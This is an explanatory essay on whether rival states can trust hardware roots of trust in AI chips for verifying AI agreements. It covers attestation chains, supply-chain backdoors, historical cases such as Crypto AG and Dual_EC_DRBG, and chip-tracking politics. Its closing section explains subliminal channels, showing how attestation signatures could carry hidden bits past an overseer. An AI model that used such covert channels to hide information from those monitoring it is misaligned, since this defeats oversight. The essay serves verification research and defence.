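# Whether a hardware root of trust can be credibly shared by rival governments

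## What is a hardware root of trust, and what would sharing one require?

A hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that the device's other security checks rely on and that nothing else on the device can check. It usually consists of a small processor, the first code that processor runs, and a few secret keys fixed in the silicon. Laptops, phones, servers and the chips that train and run AI systems all contain one. It lets a device refuse to start unapproved software and prove to someone elsewhere which software it is running. Engineers call this proof attestation, and it takes the form of a signed statement by the device about its identity and software.

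*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard description of attestation, defines roots of trust as the components that somebody has to vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them. The manufacturer normally vouches for them.

This works as long as everyone involved trusts the manufacturer, but governments checking on a rival may not. States that agreed to limit or inspect the training of powerful AI models would need to confirm that the others were complying, and one proposal is to let AI chips report on their own use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, calls the party under inspection the prover and the inspecting party the verifier ("host" and "inspector" in nuclear arms control). It describes six ways to check such an agreement. One of them, security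 features inside the chips, gives the clearest view of what the chips compute but also faces the hardest security problems, partly because the verifier may not trust whoever made the chip.

### One chip, from factory to report

The H100, a processor for AI data centres from the American company NVIDIA, is a convenient example because outsiders have worked out much of how it starts up. NVIDIA publishes only high-level overviews, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and the chip and comparing it with the company's patents.

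Suppose state P runs an H100 chip in one of its data centres, and inspectors from state V want to know whether the chip runs the firmware (its built-in control software) that the two states have agreed on. The check involves six pairs of keys. In each pair, the private key makes signatures and the public key lets anyone check them. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or thing.

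| Key | Where the private half sits | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| R, root key | with the vendor | the certificate for M |
| M, model key | with the vendor | the certificate for F |
| F, provisioning key | with the vendor's provisioning authority | a certificate for each chip's D |
| D, device identity key | in the chip's fuses | the certificate for A |
| A, attestation key | in the chip, which derives it at start-up | the attestation report |
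| S, firmware key | with the vendor | the firmware |

The foundry builds the first code, the boot ROM, into the chip as read-only memory, which nobody, including the vendor, can alter afterwards. Factory equipment burns a different D into each chip's fuses, microscopic links that can change state only once. F signs a certificate stating that the chip's D belongs to a genuine H100. V already has to assume that the boot code does what the vendor describes, that no copy of D exists outside the chip, and that F has certified only keys that are really in chips.

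In secure boot, the chip's boot code loads firmware from outside when the chip powers up, checks the signature made with S, and stops if the signature is wrong. In the H100, a chain of small processors does the checking, each verifying the next one's code before launching it. Some boards add a separate controller from another company, Microchip, which also checks the first firmware. V must assume that the holder of S has signed nothing harmful and that no flaw lets unsigned code run, although researchers have found such flaws in several large companies' products.

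Secure boot alone might let P load an old firmware version with a known hole, since the old signature is still good. So the chip also measures what it loads. It computes a hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the code changes, and the H100's report has room for 64 of these records. The chip uses measurements to make the attestation key as well. In simplified form,

A = f(u, h(c))

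where u is a secret in the fuses, c is the early firmware, h is the hash and f is a one-way function. Altered firmware produces a different A, so it cannot sign in the name of the approved version. The IETF describes such a start-up as a cascade, in which each layer measures the next before starting it. V must assume that every layer measures correctly. No layer measures the boot ROM, and for that V has only the vendor's description.

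To request a report, V sends a nonce, a random number that the chip must include in its answer so that P cannot replay an old report. The chip returns the nonce and the measurements, signed with A. V then follows the certificate chain upwards, from A to D to F to M to R. V needs a copy of R's certificate from a source it already trusts. NVIDIA's checking procedure discards the root certificate that arrives with the chain and uses a local copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false root. The local copy is V's trust anchor, which V accepts without further proof.

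Finally, V checks with an online service whether the vendor has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes the vendor publishes for each approved version. NVIDIA itself runs the services for revocation and reference values, as well as a remote service that does the whole comparison for customers.

If everything matches, V has learnt that a key the vendor certified has signed a list of hashes the vendor approves. Every check still passes if the vendor approves firmware with a backdoor (a deliberately hidden way to control the device, disable it or extract its secrets).

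NVIDIA built this machinery for confidential computing, which means running a program in a sealed part of a machine that the machine's own administrators cannot read or alter. A hospital can then process patient records on a rented server, using attestation to check that the seal is genuine before it sends any data. The hospital does not have to trust the cloud company, but it does have to trust two chip vendors, because the H100's sealed mode works only with a sealed virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. According to Gu and colleagues, the design is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software, tampers with traffic between the processors, reflashes the firmware or pulls the card out. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the wiring, and it does not guarantee that the machine will keep running.

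An agreement between rival states changes nearly all of these assumptions. Baker and colleagues note that the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the user might all collude against the verifier on a government's instructions. Several security experts they interviewed remarked that this is very different from the threats they normally plan for.

### Who can subvert the result

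Seven parties handle the chip or its keys between the chip's design and its report, and each has a way to make a false report look true.

The designer can insert a backdoor more easily than anyone else, because it writes the boot code and lays out the circuit. Checking the chip against the design won't reveal such a backdoor, since it is part of the design. Research on hardware security often treats the factory as hostile and the designer as honest. Baker and colleagues don't assume the designer is honest, so the verifier has to show both that the chip matches the claimed design and that the design has no backdoor.

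Designers describe a modern chip's behaviour in code, and software from tool suppliers turns that code into logic gates and then into a physical layout. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) examines how an attacker could corrupt that software, for instance through the open-source libraries inside it. The paper identifies 717 possible attacks, rates 60 of them highly feasible, and demonstrates three on open-source design tools. A corrupted program for generating gates can add hidden logic, and a corrupted checking program can fail to report it. Firms that sell libraries of ready-made gates, known as standard cells, have similar power to tamper with a chip. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to generate malicious circuits inside the cells themselves, which are not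 covered by a check of how the gates connect.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit made at any point in design, manufacture or packaging. Suspicion usually falls on the foundry, since most design firms send their layout to another company for fabrication. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), the foundry, a single rogue engineer there, or someone who intercepts the layout file on its way there could insert or swap logic cells in ways that are hard to discover afterwards. The packager then joins the processor to memory and other pieces of silicon. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2025) warn in *AuthenTree* that assembling parts from several vendors creates opportunities to introduce cloned or substituted components. For attestation, the main concern is the component that holds D.

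The next party is the key provisioner, which outsiders easily overlook. Caliptra 2.0 is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, with contributions from AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA. In its specification, CHIPS Alliance (2025) advises vendors to ask whether the equipment that injects each chip's secret could leak it or put the same secret into several chips, and whether the machines between the chip and the certifying authority could insert their own certificate request. In the example, an agent who got F to certify a key stored on a laptop could produce perfect reports from an H100 that does not exist. Provisioning may also happen at many sites. In NVIDIA's scheme for one of its switch units, provisioning authorities at the manufacturing facilities certify the devices directly. Encrypting the secret on its way into the chip does not solve the problem, as the IETF notes, because the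 key used to encrypt it must also have been supplied securely.

Whoever holds the firmware signing key S can change the behaviour of every chip of that model at once, without access to the factory, even years after inspections have ended.

The last party is the operator, here P, which has the chip in its own building for as long as it likes. An operator can watch the chip's power consumption for traces of a key, disturb its voltage or clock during a security check, or cut it open. Caliptra's threat model covers the first two attacks and, like NVIDIA's, leaves out the third. Leaving it out is reasonable when the operator is a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but a state laboratory may well have the microscopes and patience to carry it out.

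### Two opposed demands

The verifier wants reports that nobody can forge. This favours sealed hardware, with keys the owner cannot read, code the owner cannot replace, and perhaps a casing that erases the keys if opened.

The prover wants to leak nothing and to keep its chips running regardless of what the verifier thinks of it. It would therefore prefer to be able to take the hardware apart and to control every cable that leaves the building. These wishes conflict with the verifier's over the sealed region. Whatever stops the prover from forging a report also makes it harder for the prover to find out what else the sealed part does. This matters because a processor that handles all of an AI chip's data and is controlled by keys held abroad would be well suited to spying.

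Even an accurate report reveals information about the device. The IETF warns that knowing a device runs a weak firmware version helps an attacker target it. For separate monitoring devices, Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could cut them off from the internet, so that they cannot easily send data out and the verifier cannot signal to many of them at once. If the H100 were also cut off, its normal checking procedure would no longer work as designed, because it consults the vendor's online services. Someone would have to bring in the reference values and revocation lists by hand, and the lists would go out of date.

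Some proposals include an obvious off switch, with chips that would refuse to run work that breaks the agreed rules. Baker and colleagues value this as enforcement but regard it as open to adversarial use. Revoking certificates can be a less obvious off switch. If an agreement counted only chips with valid attestations as lawful, a vendor could put chips out of lawful use by revoking their certificates, even though the chips could still compute.

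### Five conditions for a credibly shared root of trust

Rivals credibly share a root of trust when five conditions hold and each side can confirm this without taking the other's word. A "party" means a state together with the firms it can compel, so two American companies count as one party.

1. The design hides nothing. Both sides can study the complete circuit and the first code, and neither finds a backdoor.
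2. The chip matches the design. The silicon in the data centre is what the two sides studied, with nothing added or left out.
3. No single party knows the root secrets. Nobody can sign as the chip from outside it, or certify a false chip alone.
4. No single party can change the firmware.
5. No single party can disable the device, whether by a command, by revoking a certificate or by withholding something that the device needs.

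The third condition protects the prover as much as the verifier. A vendor in V that kept a copy of D could forge a report of a violation that never happened, and P would have no technical way to clear itself.

The H100 clearly fails the first condition on this list. Gu and colleagues could not determine from outside the chip which of two on-chip processors performs attestation. They also found 1,042 register fields that still returned values to the host with the sealed mode switched on, and most registers have no public documentation of their function. Gu and colleagues say that it makes no difference to an ordinary customer which processor signs, because the customer trusts both anyway, but a rival state has no part of the chip that it already trusts. The H100 also falls short on the fourth condition, since NVIDIA alone signs the firmware.

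Caliptra does better on the first condition because its circuit design and code are public, and it allows for a signature by the chip's owner alongside the vendor's. But CHIPS Alliance declares foundry integration, physical countermeasures and testing after manufacture out of scope, which leaves the second condition to each vendor. An open root of trust could also be a decoy. Baker and colleagues caution that a verifier would have to confirm that the published block is wired into the rest of the chip and controls it.

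*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that aims to meet nearly all of these conditions. Each AI chip would sit in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a separate security chip that monitors the AI chip's use and can enforce agreed rules. The design would be open to audit, all parties would monitor the supply chain to their own satisfaction, and anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set the rules. The mechanism that responds to tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. But the proposal also allows for a rule under which the chip stops working unless it installs a firmware update about every three months. If the update needed a particular state's signature, that state could disable the chips by withholding it, which the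 fifth condition forbids.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that hardware for agreements between rival governments should make tampering evident, as International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards do, but need not make it impossible. This standard makes it easier to defend the chip adequately against its operator. It helps less against a backdoor in the original design, which would leave no evidence of tampering. Ansari also rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that if states need new chips with better security, development would take an extra two years or more, including the time for all sides to become confident that nobody has planted a backdoor.

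## Why would a state reject a trust anchor built by its rival's firms?

Nobody has publicly shown that NVIDIA's chips contain a backdoor, and the case for refusing to rely on them doesn't need anyone to. It has four premises:

1. A vendor can hide a means of control in a chip's silicon, or keep copies of its keys.
2. The vendor's government can compel the company to do so, or recruit people inside it.
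3. The buyer cannot prove that a chip has no backdoor.
4. For some uses a backdoor could do so much damage that the buyer should assume there is one.

If all four hold, a state should not accept a root of trust that its rival's firms built or keyed. The prover risks spying, shutdown and forged accusations if the verifier's firms made the chips, while the verifier risks receiving reports that hide a violation if the prover's firms made them.

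Designers, foundries and key provisioners have power over a chip, which already supports the first premise. The third premise is harder to accept because a state laboratory with enough time and money might seem able to settle the matter by inspecting the chip.

### Thompson's compiler

The classic reason for doubting this comes from software. Ken Thompson, one of the two creators of the Unix operating system, described it in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson's attack goes through a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the binary instructions a machine runs. Programmers had written the Unix compiler in the language it compiled, so each version of the compiler produced the next. An attacker proceeds as follows:

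1. Add code to the compiler that recognises the Unix login program and makes it accept an extra password.
2. Add more code that recognises the compiler's own source and puts both additions into the new binary.
3. Compile this altered compiler, install the binary, and delete the additions from the source.

The source code of both programs is now clean, but anyone who recompiles them gets the backdoor back. Thompson concluded that people can't trust code they did not entirely write themselves, and that no amount of reading source code will protect them. Such flaws get harder to find at lower levels of the machine, and Thompson thought one in microcode, the control code inside a processor, would be almost impossible to detect.

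Inspectors of a rival's chip face the same difficulty at more levels. Hashmat and colleagues showed that corrupted design tools can add hidden logic. The inspectors' own computers also rely on chips and compilers that could be compromised. Inspectors cannot find a well-made backdoor by feeding the chip inputs. If the backdoor opens only when it receives one particular 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

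*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2009) describes a good answer to Thompson's original attack. An inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary contains no hidden code and the process is repeatable, the final binary matches the suspect one bit for bit. The second compiler can have flaws, as long as it does not carry the same hidden code. Inspection can therefore rule out more than Thompson's conclusion suggests.

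This comparison is only a partial check on a chip. A match shows that a binary corresponds to its source, but a backdoor in the source would still pass. A finished chip also has no file to compare, so inspectors have to examine the physical circuit.

### Backdoors that governments arranged

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments. The company then sold many of its customers machines whose encryption the two agencies could break. The BND left in 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. In November 2020 the Swiss parliament's Control Delegation, which oversees the country's intelligence services, reported that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign agencies owned the firm and that it exported weak machines.

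The company had customers in more than 100 countries, partly because it was based in Switzerland. The Soviet Union and China suspected it of Western ties and did not buy from it. The case is strong evidence that a government can recruit a vendor. It also suggests that a trust anchor would not be acceptable to rival states just because its maker is from a neutral country.

The Clipper chip involved no secret ownership. In April 1993 the White House announced this encryption chip for telephones, with a built-in way for police to listen. Each chip had its own key, and the government split a copy into two parts:

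K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

Here ⊕ combines two strings of bits so that neither part alone reveals anything about K. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would keep one part and a Treasury office the other, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both. This protects citizens against a single rogue agency but doesn't protect a foreign government, because both agencies belong to the US government.

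Clipper also had a technical flaw. Each call carried a data field that let investigators recover the call's key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could try random fields until one passed the check, and then make encrypted calls that the government could not read. Few people bought Clipper devices, and the government gave up on the scheme.

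Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST published as a standard in 2006, is the clearest example of a fully public design in which nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading it. The generator holds a secret number s and uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, U and W. Points on the curve can be added together, and sU is the sum of s copies of U. Working out s from U and sU is infeasible. At each step, the generator outputs most of the x-coordinate of sW and uses the x-coordinate of sU as the next secret.

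Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number d for which U = dW. Then

d(sW) = s(dW) = sU

so that person can turn an output into the next secret and predict everything that follows. The output leaves out 16 bits, which adds only about 65,000 possibilities to try. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and they could not have shown it, because the points look the same either way.

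In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had worked to weaken encryption standards. The following year NIST, the US standards agency, dropped the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG from its recommendations. The NSA has never confirmed that it knew the secret number that would let it predict the generator's output.

Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, used the same generator in its firewalls. In 2015 the company disclosed that someone had altered its code, and researchers found that the intruders had replaced one of the generator's points with their own. A weakness planted by a state may therefore be exploited by someone else. This gives the state's own agencies a reason for restraint, but it also means a buyer has to worry about other intruders as well as the state.

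### The H20 dispute

China made the same argument against NVIDIA in 2025. On 31 July, about two weeks after NVIDIA said that Washington would let it resume sales of the H20, a weakened AI chip designed for China to stay within American export limits, China's internet regulator summoned the company. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, told NVIDIA to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. It published no technical findings, but cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips and American AI experts who, it said, had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could already be located and shut down remotely.

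NVIDIA said in a statement that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that such features would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). David Reber, its chief security officer, cited the Clipper chip as the mistake to avoid.

There were also technical reasons for doubt. One reader, commenting under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), noted that in a server farm that blocks outside connections, a tracking feature would either do nothing or disable the chip. A feature that disabled the chip would worry a buyer far more, and the buyer would probably notice it the first time it tested a chip offline.

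The American debate was real, however. In May 2025, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into NVIDIA's products. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster was planning a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence.

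The same month, lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The proposal, quoted in The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*, would require chipmakers to equip their hardware with "location verification". The looser version under discussion in November 2026 would accept inspections of data centres, assurances from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

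As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed the day before, when he agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By Faisal's account, the Commerce Department would have to require exporters of advanced AI chips to either track the chips' location or monitor their inventory, so an exporter might be able to comply without changing the chip.

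Whether NVIDIA could build the stricter version is in dispute. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's summary of a November interview in *MIT Technology Review*, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had promised nothing in writing but had told Foster privately that they could meet the requirements, saying "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

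This is one lawmaker's recollection, and being able to add tracking is very different from having secretly installed it. Still, it suggests that a rival can learn little from a vendor's public position. Foster also said he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip, which would be verified before the chip could connect. That would openly give Washington an off switch, which a shared root of trust must not have.

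On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers use this tool to verify the identity and location of their hardware for audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The tool was introduced in 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the new programme as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

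Fleet Intelligence judges location partly from data the servers report and partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Delays can show that a chip is near a known point, because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the question, the chip is at most

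100t kilometres

away. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the questioner. A slow reply proves little, since congestion or a deliberate pause could explain it. The method also works only if the reply really comes from the chip in question, which takes a signature made with a key inside the chip. A foreign government that doubts the vendor's handling of those keys has no reason to believe the location either.

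All of this supports the premise about government power, but none of it is a backdoor, because NVIDIA has announced it openly. In the same release, NVIDIA said that a new vice president for global intelligence would lead a team dealing with the national security and intelligence community. Three days later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully", according to the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang was talking about export rules, and any large American company would probably say the same. But an official in Beijing could conclude from these public statements that NVIDIA would follow a lawful order from Washington.

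*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from China's Fudan University, warns that if location checks became a condition of buying American chips, American regulators could gain access to the location and operating status of servers even at research institutes in Europe or Asia.

### American rules and Chinese standards

The US House Intelligence Committee had already made nearly the whole argument against Chinese equipment in its 2012 report on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications manufacturers. The committee maintained that Chinese law would oblige the companies to cooperate if Beijing asked to use their systems for malicious purposes. It considered it a monumental task to find every significant flaw in a complex product, and virtually impossible if a clever insider had planted the flaws. Given what was at stake in telephone and power networks, it recommended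 keeping both companies out of sensitive government systems, although the public version of the report did not demonstrate a backdoor.

In the defence act for 2019, Congress barred US federal agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment, and in 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving their new models for sale in the United States. Britain at first inspected Huawei's equipment, but in 2020 it ordered the company out of its 5G networks.

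China has refused foreign trust anchors and also written standards for its own. Most of the world's personal computers use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a root of trust that stores keys and measurements. Its specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body in which American companies have been prominent. In 2007 China's cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does a similar job with Chinese algorithms, now called SM2 for signatures, SM3 for hashes and SM4 for encryption.

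A later Chinese standard describes a Trusted Platform Control Module, which starts before the main processor and checks the start-up code. In an ordinary computer with a TPM, the processor runs the first code and sends the measurements to the TPM, so a compromised processor could send false ones. Under the Chinese design, a domestic chip can prevent an imported processor from starting. But it can't reveal what is inside the processor's silicon, and it would not detect a backdoor that opened later.

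Version 2.0 of the TPM specification lets manufacturers choose among sets of algorithms, including Chinese ones, and a Chinese company, Nationz, makes modules that follow it. Rivals have therefore shared a specification while each keeps the option of making its own chips and keys. An agreement on AI chips would require much more trust, because each side would have to believe the reports from the other side's chips.

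### What states buy from rivals anyway

Read strictly, the argument would also rule out domestic chips, because nobody can prove that they have no backdoor either. Hardly any advanced chip is purely domestic. American designs go to factories in Taiwan that use Dutch machines, and Chinese designers have long relied on American software. The difficulty of proof therefore applies to every chip. A state has a special reason to reject its rival's chips because the rival government has power over the vendor and would want to do damage.

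States do buy from rivals. Faisal puts NVIDIA's sales of less advanced chips in China at $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, more than a year after the H20 summons. Chinese demand for restricted chips is strong enough to support smuggling. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang as telling senators that people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. Beijing has distinguished between uses in its warnings. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for work connected with the government or national security.

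American practice has also been inconsistent. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that Army and Air Force staff had spent at least $32.8 million in one year on products with known security risks, including computers from the Chinese company Lenovo. The inspector general was criticizing these purchases, so they are better evidence that such buying is hard to prevent than that the United States had decided to trust China.

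The United States relied on a rival's hardware more deliberately when it spent two decades launching military satellites on Atlas V rockets, which used the Russian RD-180 engine. The stakes were high, but the buyer could test the engines and keep spares in case Moscow stopped deliveries, and it did not have to rely on data from the engines themselves.

A trust anchor is useful only if people believe its reports. A Chinese company that distrusts an NVIDIA chip can still disconnect it from the internet and train a model on it, but a verifier learns nothing from a chip's attestation if it distrusts that attestation. States can therefore buy each other's processors for years without coming closer to accepting each other's roots of trust.

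### If cheating only has to be likely to fail

The demand for proof may also be stricter than an agreement needs. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed a middle standard in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Earlier work mostly assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or that they will do anything. A covert adversary is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught. A protocol is secure against such an adversary, with deterrence factor ε, if honest participants detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε.

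One protocol uses spot checks. One participant prepares n encrypted copies of a circuit, and the other opens all but one, chosen at random, and uses the remaining one. A single bad copy goes undetected with probability 1/n, so with ten copies the probability of catching it, ε, is about 0.9. This takes much less computation than making cheating practically impossible.

How large ε must be depends on the stakes. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if caught. Cheating does not pay on average when εL > (1 − ε)G, or

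ε > G / (G + L)

If the penalty for being caught is four times the gain from success, a chance of detection just above 20 per cent is enough to deter cheating. The chance has to exceed 80 per cent if the gain is four times the penalty, as a state might judge when a lasting lead in AI is at stake.

For chips, this changes the third premise from a demand for proof into a question about the odds of detection. Cutting open a random sample of chips could deter a foundry that might alter some of them. It would be less of a deterrent to a designer, whose backdoor would be in every chip, because an inspector who fails to recognise it in one will probably miss it in all. It would not deter a vendor from copying a chip's identity key, because copying leaves no mark on the chip, so the chance of detection, ε, is close to zero until someone uses the key carelessly.

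Deterrence also requires that a state caught cheating suffer for it. In Aumann and Lindell's model, the honest side knows for certain when it has caught a cheat. In a real chip, a planted weakness can look like an ordinary mistake, and the vendor will say it is one. *Calling Out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) addresses part of this problem with protocols that give the honest side evidence it can show to anyone. No comparable evidence exists to show that a suspicious circuit was deliberate. The Crypto AG operation had run for almost half a century before the public learnt the full story, which was too late for exposure to deter much of it.

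A state that uses a backdoor as an off switch for its rival's chips at the start of a war reveals the backdoor, but by then it has little reason to fear diplomatic consequences. The rival therefore has reason to plan for the worst case even if the backdoor would certainly be discovered.

The premises about what vendors can do and what governments can make them do therefore hold in general, at least for the United States and China. The other two depend on the use:

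| Use of a rival's chip | Main danger | Does the case for rejection hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial computing | Theft of data, loss of supply | Usually not; the owner can isolate the chips and keep alternatives |
| Military and critical government systems | Spying, shutdown in a crisis | Yes |
| Prover's chips, made by the verifier's firms | Spying, forged accusations, shutdown | Yes for forgery and shutdown; isolation reduces the risk of spying |
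| Prover's chips, made by its own firms, as the verifier's only evidence | A hidden violation | Yes |
| The same chips, alongside independent evidence | A hidden violation | Less strongly; the evidence together must make cheating likely enough to fail |

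## What did nuclear arms control learn about electronics that both sides must trust?

American and Russian weapons laboratories have worked on a smaller version of this problem for decades. A treaty to dismantle nuclear warheads needs a way to confirm that the object entering the dismantling plant is a real warhead. Its radiation would show that, but a full measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the nuclear material inside, which every nuclear state keeps secret. Since the early 1990s, the usual solution has been an information barrier, a device that measures the object, processes the data inside a closed system and displays only pass or fail, typically as a green or red light.

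The host and the inspector both have to trust this device. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) distinguishes two tasks. The host has to certify the device, making sure that it leaks no secrets, even when it malfunctions. The inspector has to authenticate it, making sure that the light reflects a true measurement and that the host has no hidden switch for turning it green. These tasks conflict because the inspector may want to take the device apart after an inspection, but by then it may hold secret data, so the host will want to keep it.

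### Sensors on a rival's test site

Engineers first faced this problem when they tried to monitor nuclear tests. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades working out how a state could trust data from sensors on its rival's territory. Protecting the sensors physically was fairly simple. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes seismometers placed in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole, which was then filled with concrete. The seismometers would detect most attempts to dig them out.

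The data were harder to protect because the host wanted to read everything the sensor sent, in case the sensor was also spying, while the other side wanted to be sure that the host had not altered the readings. Gustavus Simmons, who headed Sandia's work on cryptography, described a way to satisfy both in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key. The host holds a matching key that can only decrypt, so it can read each message before passing it on but can't forge one.

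The designers also had to plan for a government disowning genuine data, for instance by claiming that the official who held the key had defected and forged an embarrassing reading. The sensor package would therefore generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Neither side would believe that equipment built by the other had no hidden functions, so some proposed protocols had the builder supply several devices and let the other side dismantle a sample.

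In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons announced a complete technical solution. It links authentication channels from all the parties, so that each has to trust only the part it contributed, and nobody can forge data undetected unless every party joins in. But Simmons assumed that the sensor worked as agreed and that any cheating would happen to the data afterwards. With AI chips, the main dispute is whether the device works as agreed.

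### Ten hidden bits in a missile count

Simmons had found a weakness in this kind of scheme in 1978. The United States was then considering a way to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles under SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, without revealing where they were. It would have worked like this:

1. The United States moves 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, using trucks that look the same whether loaded or empty. A Soviet first strike would have to hit every silo.
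2. Each silo contains a sealed sensor with a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Only the Americans know which sensor is in which silo.
3. On request, each sensor reports "missile" or "no missile" in an encrypted message that only a genuine module could have made.
4. An American facility decrypts the message, checks that it contains nothing else, and forwards it to Moscow.
5. Moscow counts the reports. More than 100 missiles would be a violation.

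The missiles are safe only if each report carries a single bit of information. Ten more bits could identify a silo, because ten bits can distinguish 1,024 silos. Simmons realised that a Soviet module could send extra bits even though the Americans read every message.

In the simplest version, the module secretly holds two encryption keys, e₁ and e₂. Both turn the message m into valid ciphertexts, and the Americans' key d decrypts either one back to m:

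D(E₁(m)) = D(E₂(m)) = m

The module encrypts the message m with key e₁ to send a hidden 0 and with key e₂ to send a hidden 1. The American facility decrypts the ciphertext, finds the message it expected, and forwards it. Moscow also decrypts it, then encrypts m with each key to see which result matches the ciphertext it received. The Americans' check cannot detect the hidden bit, because the bit lies in the choice between two ciphertexts that decrypt to the same message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

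Digital signatures offered much more room. In a scheme that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s, the signer has a secret number u and works with a public prime p and a public number g. To sign m, the signer picks a random r, computes x = gʳ (mod p) and solves

m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

for y. The signature is the pair (x, y), and anyone can check it with the signer's public key. But the signer can use a secret message in place of the random r. An accomplice who knows u recovers it from

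r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1)

and the signature still passes every public check. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one. By the time of *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons could report that the most popular signature schemes had room for a couple of hundred hidden bits.

The accomplice can read the hidden message without knowing the signing key. In Anderson's example, the signer tries different random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the message, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The remedy is to use a scheme such as RSA, which can work without a random number and so leaves the signer nothing to choose.

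An AI chip could also leak secrets through its attestation reports if it signs them using a random number. At ten bits per report, a chip with a backdoor could pass a 256-bit encryption key to a foreign vendor in 26 reports, and a prover who read all of them would see nothing wrong. An agreement could prevent this by requiring a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each report, and by having the prover check each signature before the report leaves the building.

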